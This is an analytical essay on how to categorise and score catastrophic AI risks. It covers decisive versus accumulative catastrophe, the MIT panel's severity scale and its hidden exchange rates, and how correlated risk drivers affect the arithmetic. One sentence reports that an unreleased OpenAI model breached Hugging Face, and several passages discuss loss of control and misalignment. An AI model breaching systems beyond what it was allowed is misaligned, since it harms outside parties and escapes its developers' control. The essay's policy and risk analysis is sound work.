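Existential catastrophes alone could happen in very different ways. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses. On the *decisive* hypothesis, the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence that takes over the world's resources to make paperclips. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

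Decisive and accumulative catastrophes differ in source, spread and pace. A decisive catastrophe starts with one AI system, reaches almost every part of society and accelerates unchecked. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many AI systems, each disrupting a limited area such as finance or public debate, and grows as the disruptions make each other worse.

Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has spread in democracies as well as dictatorships. None of these harms is existential on its own. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets collapse, distrust and disinformation hinder attempts to restore order, and governments with crises at home fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts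 grow into larger wars. In a healthier society, the same cyberattack might have caused only a few weeks of severe disruption.

This distinction divides existential risk by mechanism, but it also groups together dangers that people usually treat separately. In 2023 the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his worries differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Under the accumulative hypothesis, the harms that ethicists study could be early stages of an existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had already suggested ways existing AI could affect existential risks from other sources. Grey and Segerie have since used Kasirzadeh's two terms to divide systemic risks, classing mass unemployment and power concentration as accumulative.

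One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed this when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. This explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from most of the pandemic's disruption. Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and calls for monitoring and computer simulations, which researchers still have to develop. For now the hypothesis rests on a thought experiment. The paperclip story is also a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh claims only that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible.

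The two kinds of catastrophe also need different oversight. Kasirzadeh recommends centralized control to guard against a decisive catastrophe, with international monitoring of advanced AI development similar to the regime against nuclear proliferation. Many bodies would guard against an accumulative one by each watching one sector and sharing what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

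### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic harm separately, and argue that protecting against one AI danger can make another worse. They expect AI to spread gradually and stay under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

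A legislature that resolves to reduce "catastrophic AI risk" still has to decide whether to restrict or encourage open models, which anyone can download, because different risks can call for opposite policies. To contain a superintelligence, a government would want powerful AI in as few hands as possible, perhaps by requiring a license to build it, but licenses would also reduce competition and concentrate power. To guard against monopolies and abusive governments, it would want many people to have powerful AI, perhaps through open models, but nobody could take such a model back if it turned out to be uncontrollable.

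Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers can't prevent most misuse through safeguards in the model itself. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is advertising a product or stealing passwords, so the main defenses have to be outside the model, such as email filters and secure browsers. They even argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk, because controls on dangerous materials work whether or not the attacker used AI.

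That conclusion confuses the cause of a risk with its remedy. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and access to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to make that number many times larger. If so, AI is a cause of the added risk even if the best defense is in the DNA supply chain. Risks with different causes can also share a defense. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect stronger infrastructure and cybersecurity to protect against both misaligned systems and criminals. FAS and FLI's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for US policymakers, says that AI worsens existing cyber, information and weapons risks, but covers them in one framework.

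Risks also differ in the type of uncertainty involved. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if the true risk might be zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a roughly 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled out an impact. By contrast, a 10 percent chance of nuclear war within a decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation is unlikely to resolve it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative AI risk they discuss. They argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

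*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objects to creating a category of speculative risks and then giving it low priority. Astronomers' response to the asteroid supports this objection, since they studied a speculative risk urgently. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor more research on AI risks, so the disagreement is partly about what to do before that research is done. An unreleased OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face also counts against their reliance on gradual adoption, because it shows that a system can do damage before its developer releases it.

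How much the common source matters depends largely on how fast AI advances. AI Futures Project expects AI to begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's limits no longer hold. In that case, one system could cause every catastrophe on the list, and controlling it would matter more than any email filter. If AI spreads slowly, hospitals, banks and power companies have time to build their own defenses. Kapoor and Narayanan add in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a defense that relies on a single chokepoint fails if one technical breakthrough makes powerful models cheap. They concede that spreading defenses across society requires cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has not managed well.

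### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Another objection to the label is that it draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, recounts how the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already posed risks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues more broadly that stories of existential risk divert policy attention and funding from observable problems such as bias and lost jobs, and lead the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

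Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in individuals. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

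Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact if they happened. Not every experiment included all three ratings. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

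| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
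| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May suggests distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, regardless of which headlines they had read.

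This is good evidence against a simple version of the objection, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. The experiments don't support so broad a rule, because respondents can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget has to give up something to fund a program. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open how institutions set agendas and allocate funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

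There is less evidence on institutions. The $600 million for the Future of Life Institute shows that existential risk attracts money, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias. OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a severe risk is a clearer example of how a category can affect a company's priorities, although OpenAI's other policies still cover persuasion. The press doesn't seem to neglect tangible harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation was more prominent in news coverage than in academic papers on AI risk, where it ranked seventh among the categories.

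People who want public support for AI regulation may have a practical reason to avoid the label. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public engagement. Based partly on a test of messages on 1,063 people, they report that concern rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

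### What the risks share

The claim that these risks have a common cause holds better for some pairs than for others. In both an AI-assisted biological attack and a sudden loss of control, a dangerous model is part of the cause, and its developer can test it, guard it or decide not to build it. In a lasting concentration of power, the model may work exactly as its developer intended. A safeguard against one of these risks can also make another worse. For example, training AI systems to follow instructions reliably makes a loss of control less likely, but it also makes the systems more useful to a dictator.

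Risks can be grouped by level of harm even if they have different causes. The British register compares floods with terrorist attacks, though they work differently. But the argument that people can't learn from failure applies to fewer risks than its supporters suggest. It is strongest for sudden, irreversible disasters, which are only part of the category. A pandemic that killed two million people would be a catastrophe on the MIT scale, but the survivors could learn from it, as people did from Covid-19. Accumulative catastrophes would also give some warning, because smaller disruptions come first.

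The case for a single institution is the weakest of the three. An authority over AI development could enforce tests, security and limits on training, which are the main measures needed against a loss of control. It would be poorly suited to running vaccine programs or breaking up monopolies. It might also become dangerous itself, because whoever controlled it would control everyone else's access to the most powerful AI.

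### One severity test, several managers

A middle position is to apply the same severity test to every risk and then assign each risk to the bodies best able to reduce it. Britain takes a similar approach to emergencies, in which departments assess them on a common set of scales. For AI, a model regulator could oversee containment and security to prevent a loss of control. Health agencies and DNA suppliers could handle most of the defense against biological attacks, while developers restrict access to the most dangerous models. Courts, competition authorities and election officials would guard against a concentration of power, and would need to be independent of the government they might have to restrain.

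SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from a Singapore conference on AI, supports part of this approach. It calls for a way to identify which risks count as catastrophic, then lists questions to answer about each one: what the warning signs are, who should watch for them, who decides whether the risk is worth taking, and how society could recover. It acknowledges that people may not agree on what a catastrophe is, and that several kinds of risk require more people and resources than one.

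Separate managers can miss dangers that span more than one of their areas. Kasirzadeh calls this the *risk fragmentation problem*. Teams that study discrimination, cyberattacks and extinction use different terms and methods, and harm can build up in areas that no team covers. Separate managers may also each reject a safeguard, like the $5 billion security program, that is worth its cost only for its combined benefits. Kasirzadeh proposes combining monitoring in each sector with central oversight of advanced AI development.

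Some central body would also have to settle conflicts between regulators, for instance when the model regulator wants to ban open models and the competition authority wants more of them. It could do this without taking over the work of either. But it would need a severity test that counts lost freedom as well as deaths and financial losses. Otherwise a dictatorship established without bloodshed would not meet the threshold, and no one would be responsible for preventing it.

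## Whether deaths, money, rights and political power can share one scale

A severity test that counts lost freedom as well as deaths and money needs an exchange rate between the three. Whoever writes the scale's anchors sets that rate, often unintentionally.

### Exchange rates hidden in the anchors

The top level of the MIT panel's scale groups together 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses and a locked-in authoritarian regime, which implies the $100,000 per death worked out earlier. US agencies use a *value of a statistical life* about 140 times higher. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives the Department of Transportation's current figure, updated for prices and incomes, as $14.2 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, with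 a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying that would together prevent one death on average. It is not the price of saving a particular person. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for such a reduction over the next year, which puts the value at $10 million. Agencies use such figures to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

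At the health department's central estimate of $14.1 million per death, a million deaths are as bad as a loss of $14.1 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion is as bad as about 7,000 deaths. The MIT anchors can therefore give the less harmful of two disasters the higher rating. Under those anchors, a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be catastrophic, while a pandemic that killed 900,000 people and cost $9 billion would only be severe. At $14.1 million per death, the pandemic would be about 85 times worse.

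The rate also changes from one part of the scale to another. The table counts casualties as deaths.

| Point on the MIT scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied value of a death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of level 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Start of level 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| End of level 4 | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Start of level 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

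Level 4 covers a 10,000-fold range of deaths but only a 100-fold range of monetary losses, so the implied value of a death falls by a factor of 100 from the bottom of the level to the top.

American figures may be unsuitable for a worldwide disaster, since they come from what people in a rich country would pay to avoid small risks. But even a value ten times lower would be 14 times the rate at the start of level 5. A better defense of the scale is that Saeri and colleagues did not present it as a table of exchange rates. They warn that the anchors might not be equivalent, suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million, and recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on the anchors.

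The number of deaths that a lock-in is counted as equal to can make a large difference to how risks compare. The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks and 18 percent for power centralization. Suppose every catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks killed exactly a million people and every catastrophe from centralized power was a lock-in. If the two outcomes are equally bad, weapons and cyberattacks rank slightly higher. If a lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, the risk from centralized power is equivalent to 18 million expected deaths, compared with 210,000 for weapons and cyberattacks.

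Some of the anchors for rights are also hard to defend when compared with anchors at nearby levels. "Apartheid-like conditions" are at level 4, while a power failure across several countries is at level 5. The scale doesn't give a duration for either, although a blackout might last a week and apartheid in South Africa lasted more than four decades.

### What averaging the levels does

Even if the anchors at each level matched perfectly, an average of the level numbers could still mislead. Suppose that risk A has a 50 percent chance of level 3 harm and a 50 percent chance of level 4. Risk B has a 37.5 percent chance of level 1 and a 62.5 percent chance of level 5. Their averages are identical:

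A: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5

B: 0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 5 = 3.5

If level 1 stands for no deaths, level 3 for 10, level 4 for 10,000 and level 5 for 1 million, risk A has about 5,000 expected deaths and risk B has 625,000, or 125 times as many. The four assumed death counts all fit the MIT anchors or lie at their edge.

The same arithmetic can put a dangerous risk near the bottom of a ranking. A risk with a 0.5 percent chance of level 5 and a 99.5 percent chance of level 1 has an average level of 1.02, so it looks negligible next to risk A, even though both have 5,000 expected deaths.

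Analysts can avoid this by averaging deaths or dollars instead of levels, but the political column has no such unit. It runs from voter suppression at level 3 to authoritarian takeover at level 4 and lock-in at level 5. To average these outcomes, someone would have to say how many times worse each one is than the one before. Whether anyone can say that is an ethical question.

### Trading harms, ranking them and refusing to trade

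Consistency is a strong argument for the view that all harms can be traded at some rate. Suppose a government spends $50 million for every life it saves in one program and $1 million in another. Moving $100 million from the expensive program to the cheap one would give up two lives and save 100, so a government that refuses to compare the programs lets 98 more people die than it has to. The same reasoning applies to freedom and money, or freedom and lives, and it leads to a weighted sum of all harms.

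In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency said its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the change applied to the value of lives saved. The uncertainty is real, but an agency can express it with a range, as the health department does. An official who sees a rule's costs in dollars and its benefits in another form still has to decide whether the rule is worth having, and now nobody can check what value that decision put on a life.

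Others doubt that a correct rate always exists. Chang (2013) notes in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that "incommensurable" basically means that two items "lack a common measure", but that philosophers use the word for several loosely related ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a broad reading of "common measure" on which a ranking is enough, so two things are incommensurable only if neither is better and they aren't equally good. On a narrower reading, harms can be incommensurable even when people agree on how to rank them. People might agree that a genocide is worse than a burglary but be unable to say how many times worse, in which case they could rank the harms but not add or average them.

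A well-known argument supports the stronger claim that some harms can't be ranked. Suppose a panel can't decide whether a pandemic that kills 2 million people is worse than a dictatorship that rules 50 million people for a century. If the two were equally bad, adding 1,000 deaths to the pandemic would make it worse than the dictatorship. But the panel would probably still be undecided, so the two were not equal. No pair of scores can represent this, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another. A skeptic can answer that the panel doesn't know enough about life under the dictatorship, and that a better-informed panel would find an exchange rate between the two harms. It is hard to tell from the panel's answers alone which explanation is right.

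If some harms can't be ranked against each other, the appropriate scoring rule is a partial ranking, in which one risk ranks above another only if it is at least as bad on every criterion and worse on at least one. If two risks had independent random scores with no ties, the chance that either ranked above the other would be 25 percent with three criteria, but only 0.2 percent with the ten areas of harm on the MIT scale. Real harms tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher, but many pairs would remain unranked. The Dutch practice of testing several sets of weights can rank more of them.

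A third group gives some harms fixed priority over others. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses Cardinal Newman's view that pain and sin are both bad, but that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least amount of sin. Parfit considers such a view coherent, and more plausible when the two things belong to quite different categories. Someone might similarly think that no economic loss could be as bad as the smallest loss of political freedom. The scoring rule would then rank risks by their effect on freedom and use the other criteria only to break ties.

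The choice of rule can change the result completely. The table applies each rule to the invented scores from the discussion of weights. There, the loss of control scored at least as high as the biological attack on every criterion, and the concentration of power scored lowest for deaths but highest for political order.

| Scoring rule | Assumption | Result, worst risk first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | Every harm trades at some rate | Loss of control, biological attack, concentration of power |
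| Partial ranking | Some harms have no common measure | Loss of control ranks above the biological attack, and concentration of power has no place in the order |
| Fixed priority for political order | No amount of other harm outweighs political harm | Concentration of power, loss of control, biological attack |

Fixed priority is the hardest of these rules to accept once likelihood is taken into account. If political freedom always comes first, a one-in-a-million chance of a coup outranks a certain pandemic. A defender can limit the priority to very serious violations, but that requires a threshold, and if two almost identical violations fell on either side of it, only one would get priority.

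Many people who say that rights can't be traded are talking about actions more than outcomes. They would object to a government that imprisoned innocent biologists to make an attack less likely, even if this saved far more people than it harmed. Their principle rules out certain safeguards before anyone compares the rest, so an analyst can combine it with any of the three scoring rules. It doesn't determine whether a coup is worse than a pandemic. Some defenders of rights allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and every catastrophic risk might qualify for one.

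A partial ranking with an agreed range of weights seems the most honest way to report a comparison, since it shows which results depend on contested values. But it isn't enough to divide a budget. A minister who has to do that will trade harms against each other at some rate, and might as well state the rate.

### How much worse extinction is

The MIT scale puts "existential threat to humanity" in the same cell as more than a million deaths, although extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. Even that ratio may be too small, depending on how much people not yet born should count.

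Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit argues that the difference between the two wars is much greater. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second only 82 million more. But the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilization might last for a very long time. If 100 million people would otherwise be born every year for the next million years, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives.

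A similar argument about political power arose during the Cold War, when people asked whether it would be better to be "red or dead", meaning to live under communist domination or to die in a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) considered that comparison too narrow because it left out people in other countries and, above all, future generations. Including them makes a war that might end humanity look much worse, but it also makes domination look worse if the regime never ends.

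If we judge outcomes by adding up future lives, with no limit to the value of additional lives, some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than 10 billion people with excellent lives. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion. Judging outcomes by the average quality of life avoids it but has worse results. In one of Parfit's examples, a new disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists produce only enough antidote for France. All other nations die out, and the French are slightly worse off than they would have been. Since the French had the best lives to begin with, the average for future people goes up, so judging by the average implies that the disease was a good thing.

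Other philosophers count only people who already exist. They hold that nobody is worse off for never having been born, so the last step in Parfit's comparison is bad only because of the 82 million deaths and what the victims lose. This view fits the common conviction that killing a person is much worse than not having a child.

A difficulty for this view is that large decisions change who is born. Parfit's *The Further Future* (1983) describes a community that chooses a risky energy policy, which raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries the victims are people who would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living overall, the choice made none of them worse off, yet most people would still call it wrong. The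 same problem arises for a permanent dictatorship, because after a few generations all of its subjects would owe their existence partly to the regime. Counting only people alive today would therefore leave out nearly all the harm that makes a lasting concentration of power worse than a temporary one.

People can care about the distant future without adding up lives. Adams (1989), who disagrees strongly with Parfit's impersonal ethics, bases this concern on a commitment to humanity's future as a project shared across generations. Extinction would end the project, and a permanent tyranny might ruin it. This view explains why both are especially bad, but it doesn't provide a number for a scale.

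For many decisions about AI, the disagreement over counting future generations matters less than it seems. Forecasters in the tournament mentioned earlier put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 percent. With the present population, that means 246 million expected deaths, which would justify a great deal of effort even if future generations counted for nothing. The disagreement does matter when a smaller disaster is more likely. A 10 percent chance of a pandemic that killed half of humanity would mean 410 million expected deaths. Someone who counted only existing people would put preventing the pandemic first, while someone who counted all future people would put preventing extinction first.

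Analysts who don't want to settle this dispute can report the probability of extinction separately from that of other catastrophes, so that readers can apply their own view of the future. They can't do this with a single top level that starts at a million deaths, or at 500 million as in the method of Wisakanto and colleagues, because that level combines extinction with lesser catastrophes.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

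If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, even a very small chance of it outweighs almost everything else. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 50 million would save 2 million lives on average, so it would be worth as much as saving 2 million people for certain. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so the ranking would depend on guesses about very small probabilities. Anyone could also move a danger to the top of the ranking by describing a large enough loss.

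One response is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, such as 1 in a million. But the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the risks. If 100 separate routes to extinction each had a probability of 1 in 2 million, an analyst would ignore all of them, although their combined probability would be about 1 in 20,000. Combining related routes before applying the cutoff helps if people agree on which routes belong together.

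Another response is to put an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be. Parfit thinks most people already accept such a limit on the value of extra happy lives within any period, but he argues that the badness of extra suffering can have no limit. If only the value of happy lives is limited, a future with billions of happy people for every person who suffers could count as worse than no future at all. Limiting both would avoid this, but then making a sufficiently bad disaster even worse would hardly matter.

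Some people accept that small chances of enormous losses should come first. They can point out that reluctance to agree may come from a poor feel for very large numbers. The objection to putting such risks first has little force against estimates like 3 percent, which is roughly the chance of being dealt three of a kind or better in five-card poker. It becomes serious when a risk is on the list only because analysts count the trillions of people who might live in the future, as well as those alive now.

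### Which victims count for how much

A count of deaths treats all victims alike, which many people consider the only fair approach. Others think that a child who dies loses more than an 80-year-old. A pathogen that killed a million 10-year-olds would take roughly 70 million years of life, while one that killed a million 80-year-olds would take about 9 million. Both are at the threshold of the top MIT level. Kearsley also values each year of life at $611,000, which is $14.1 million divided by the remaining years of a 40-year-old, with later years discounted at 3 percent. On that basis, saving someone who has five years left to live is worth about $3 million.

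American regulators have found it hard to defend valuing lives differently by age. In 2003 the EPA caused an outcry with a "senior discount", which gave a lower value to the lives of people over 65, and agencies have avoided such discounts since. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that doubled the value of a statistical life for people under 18 in sensitivity analyses, but it returned to one value for all ages in February 2026. In its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026), the commission objected that the doubling relied on only four studies, some of them with parents in Milan or Orlando, and that a person's value would fall by half on their 18th birthday. It also worried that rules to protect older people would get lower priority.

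Differences in income raise a harder problem for global risks. In *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) note that the value of a statistical life depends on income, and want analysts to examine separately how benefits and costs fall on different populations. If the value rose in proportion to income, a million deaths in a country with a tenth of the average US income would count the same as 100,000 American deaths. An agency that ranked AI risks by these values would direct protection toward richer people.

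Counting every death equally avoids this, but the financial anchors have a similar flaw. On the MIT scale, a $100 billion loss is catastrophic whether it is spread evenly over the world's population or falls on 10 million people. Each person would lose about $12 in the first case and $10,000 in the second, which in a poor country could be years of income.

Totals can also hide the destruction of a particular group. If a regime used AI to find and kill all 500,000 members of a people, the death toll would put the crime at level 4, even though a whole culture would be gone. Analysts could add a criterion for how concentrated the harm is, or give more weight to victims who are already badly off.

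A fairness rule for catastrophes has to treat the disappearance of poor people as a loss, and a rule that favors whichever outcome is best for its worst-off people does not. Parfit shows that such a rule would again favor the outcome in which only France survives, even if the disease made the French much worse off, as long as they still had better lives than the poorest nation would otherwise have had.

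### Animals and AI systems

Leaving a victim off the scale gives that victim zero weight. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their study probably undercounts risks to animals. The environmental anchors include species extinction and ecosystem collapse, but no anchor covers the suffering of individual animals. If someone used AI to design a disease that killed a billion chickens, raters could count the farmers' losses and any environmental damage, but not the harm to the chickens. If an analyst gave a chicken's death a thousandth of the weight of a human death, the disease would count as a million human deaths and reach the top level.

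Few people would agree on that weight. Parfit thinks that pigs outside factory farms probably have lives worth living, but finds it plausible that no number of such lives could be as valuable as the life of Socrates. That would give humans fixed priority over animals, which would matter only when two risks were equally bad for people. Most of the published scales give animals even less weight than this.

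A further problem is that nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer. When the MIT panelists rated AI welfare, some assigned responsibility for preventing harm to the AI systems themselves, and others for preventing harm to humans. One expert was more than 99.999 percent sure that there was no risk, but thought that developers who did create systems capable of suffering might instantly cause suffering "many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming ever put together".

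At a probability of one in a million, such an outcome would have to be as bad as a trillion human deaths to equal the certain loss of a million people. Whether it could be that bad depends on how much a program's suffering counts, which no measurement can currently settle. The expert's comment therefore involves two unsolved problems, how to treat a tiny probability and how much moral weight to give the victim.

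Another panelist worried about the opposite mistake, that people may make harmful decisions because they believe current AI systems have welfare to protect. In this expert's view, they very probably have none. Those decisions would harm humans, so the existing scale can already measure that part of the risk. For possible harm to the systems themselves, analysts could separately report the probability that they can suffer, the number of systems and the kind of treatment, without converting them into deaths or dollars.

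## How social, economic and geopolitical conditions enter the assessment

The MIT panel rated a race between AI developers among the most severe of the 24 risks. A race causes harm indirectly, by leading developers to do things such as release a model before they have finished testing it. Unemployment and international tension hurt people directly and also make other disasters more likely. An analyst therefore has to decide where in an assessment such conditions belong.

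### Harm, risk or driver

An assessment can treat a social condition as a kind of harm, as a separate risk, or as a *risk driver*, a condition that makes other risks more likely or more severe.

| Condition | As a kind of harm | As a risk with its own row | As a driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition between developers or states | A trade war over computer chips costs billions | "Competitive dynamics" in the MIT survey | A developer skips safety tests and releases a dangerous model |
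| Unemployment | Workers lose their income | "Inequality and unemployment" in the MIT survey | Mass unemployment leads to political instability |
| War and international tension | Soldiers and civilians die | Chin's geopolitical category | Armies give AI systems more control to keep up with a rival |

Any of these choices can work, but an analyst who makes more than one may count the same disaster several times. The MIT panelists' written reasons suggest this happened. One panelist raised the scores for competitive dynamics because cutting corners on safety could lead to severe disasters. Another gave governance failure a 40 percent chance of catastrophe because it causes other harms, including races, and mentioned autonomous weapons as an example. A disaster involving such weapons could therefore count under governance failure, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks. Panelists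 also cited suicides linked to chatbots when rating both competitive dynamics and the loss of human agency.

The categories allow some double counting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that an AI-assisted biological attack fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". In their supplement, they describe the 24 categories as designed to be mutually exclusive, but in a footnote to the main text they write that the categories' creators did not treat them that way.

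The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 21.0 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 21.5 percent if the two categories covered almost entirely the same disasters, and 38 percent if they covered separate and independent ones.

Even when an assessment counts economic conditions only once, it has to decide whether to offset losses with gains elsewhere. A panelist in the study by Saeri and colleagues pointed out that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost a year's work, the loss would be catastrophic on the survey's scale, even if society was flourishing. Subtracting everyone else's gains would hide what happened to the engineers, while ignoring those gains would make a prosperous economy look like a disaster. An analyst can avoid both mistakes by reporting losses and gains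 separately.

### What a shared driver does to the arithmetic

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a race between developers. An AI-assisted biological attack has a 20 percent chance of happening with a race and a 5 percent chance without one, and the same goes for a sudden loss of control. Apart from the race, nothing links the two disasters. Then

chance of each disaster = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 12.5%

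chance of both = 0.5 × 0.20² + 0.5 × 0.05² = 2.1%.

An analyst who assumed that the two disasters were independent would put the chance of both at 0.125², or 1.6 percent. The true chance is about a third higher, which matters to a government whose emergency plans cover only one disaster at a time.

Suppose the analyst also gives the race its own row, scored by the chance that a race happens and at least one of the disasters follows. That chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8²), or 18 percent. The three rows then add up to 43 percent, although the chance of at least one disaster is only 23 percent.

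A better way to score the race is to compare the expected number of disasters with and without it. That number is 0.25 as things stand and 0.10 without a race, so the race accounts for 0.15. The 0.15 is already included in the 0.25, so the analyst shouldn't add it to the other rows, but it helps in choosing where to act. A treaty that reliably prevented the race would avert more disasters on average (0.15) than a biosecurity program that stopped every biological attack (0.125).

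### Why 18 risks at 10 percent don't make 85 percent

The same reasoning applies to the 18 risks at or above the MIT panel's 10 percent threshold. The table adds two intermediate cases to the extremes worked out earlier, in which the risks are either fully independent or all the same disaster. Every risk has exactly a 10 percent chance in every row, and only the links between the risks differ from row to row.

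| How the 18 risks are linked | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
| --- | --- |
| No links | 85% |
| A driver has a 50% chance; each risk has an 18% chance with it and 2% without | 64% |
| A driver has a 20% chance; each risk has a 46% chance with it and 1% without | 33% |
| All 18 are names for the same disaster | 10% |

The chance could also be higher than 85 percent if one catastrophe tended to prevent others. For example, an economic collapse that stopped AI development would prevent a later loss of control. Saeri and colleagues expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated, but did not ask the panel how strongly.

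The expected number of catastrophes is 1.8 in each of the first three rows of the table, so a lower figure in the table doesn't mean a safer world. In the third row, most futures contain no catastrophe, but an average of about eight follow if the driver appears.

### Mapping the links

*Cross-impact analysis* collects estimates of such links. Experts estimate how likely each event is, then how that likelihood would change if another event happened. Their answers go into a table called a cross-impact matrix. The matrix for the race example is below.

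| If this happens | Chance of a race | Chance of a biological attack | Chance of a loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing is known yet | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Race | – | 20% | 20% |
| Biological attack | 80% | – | 17% |
| Loss of control | 80% | 17% | – |

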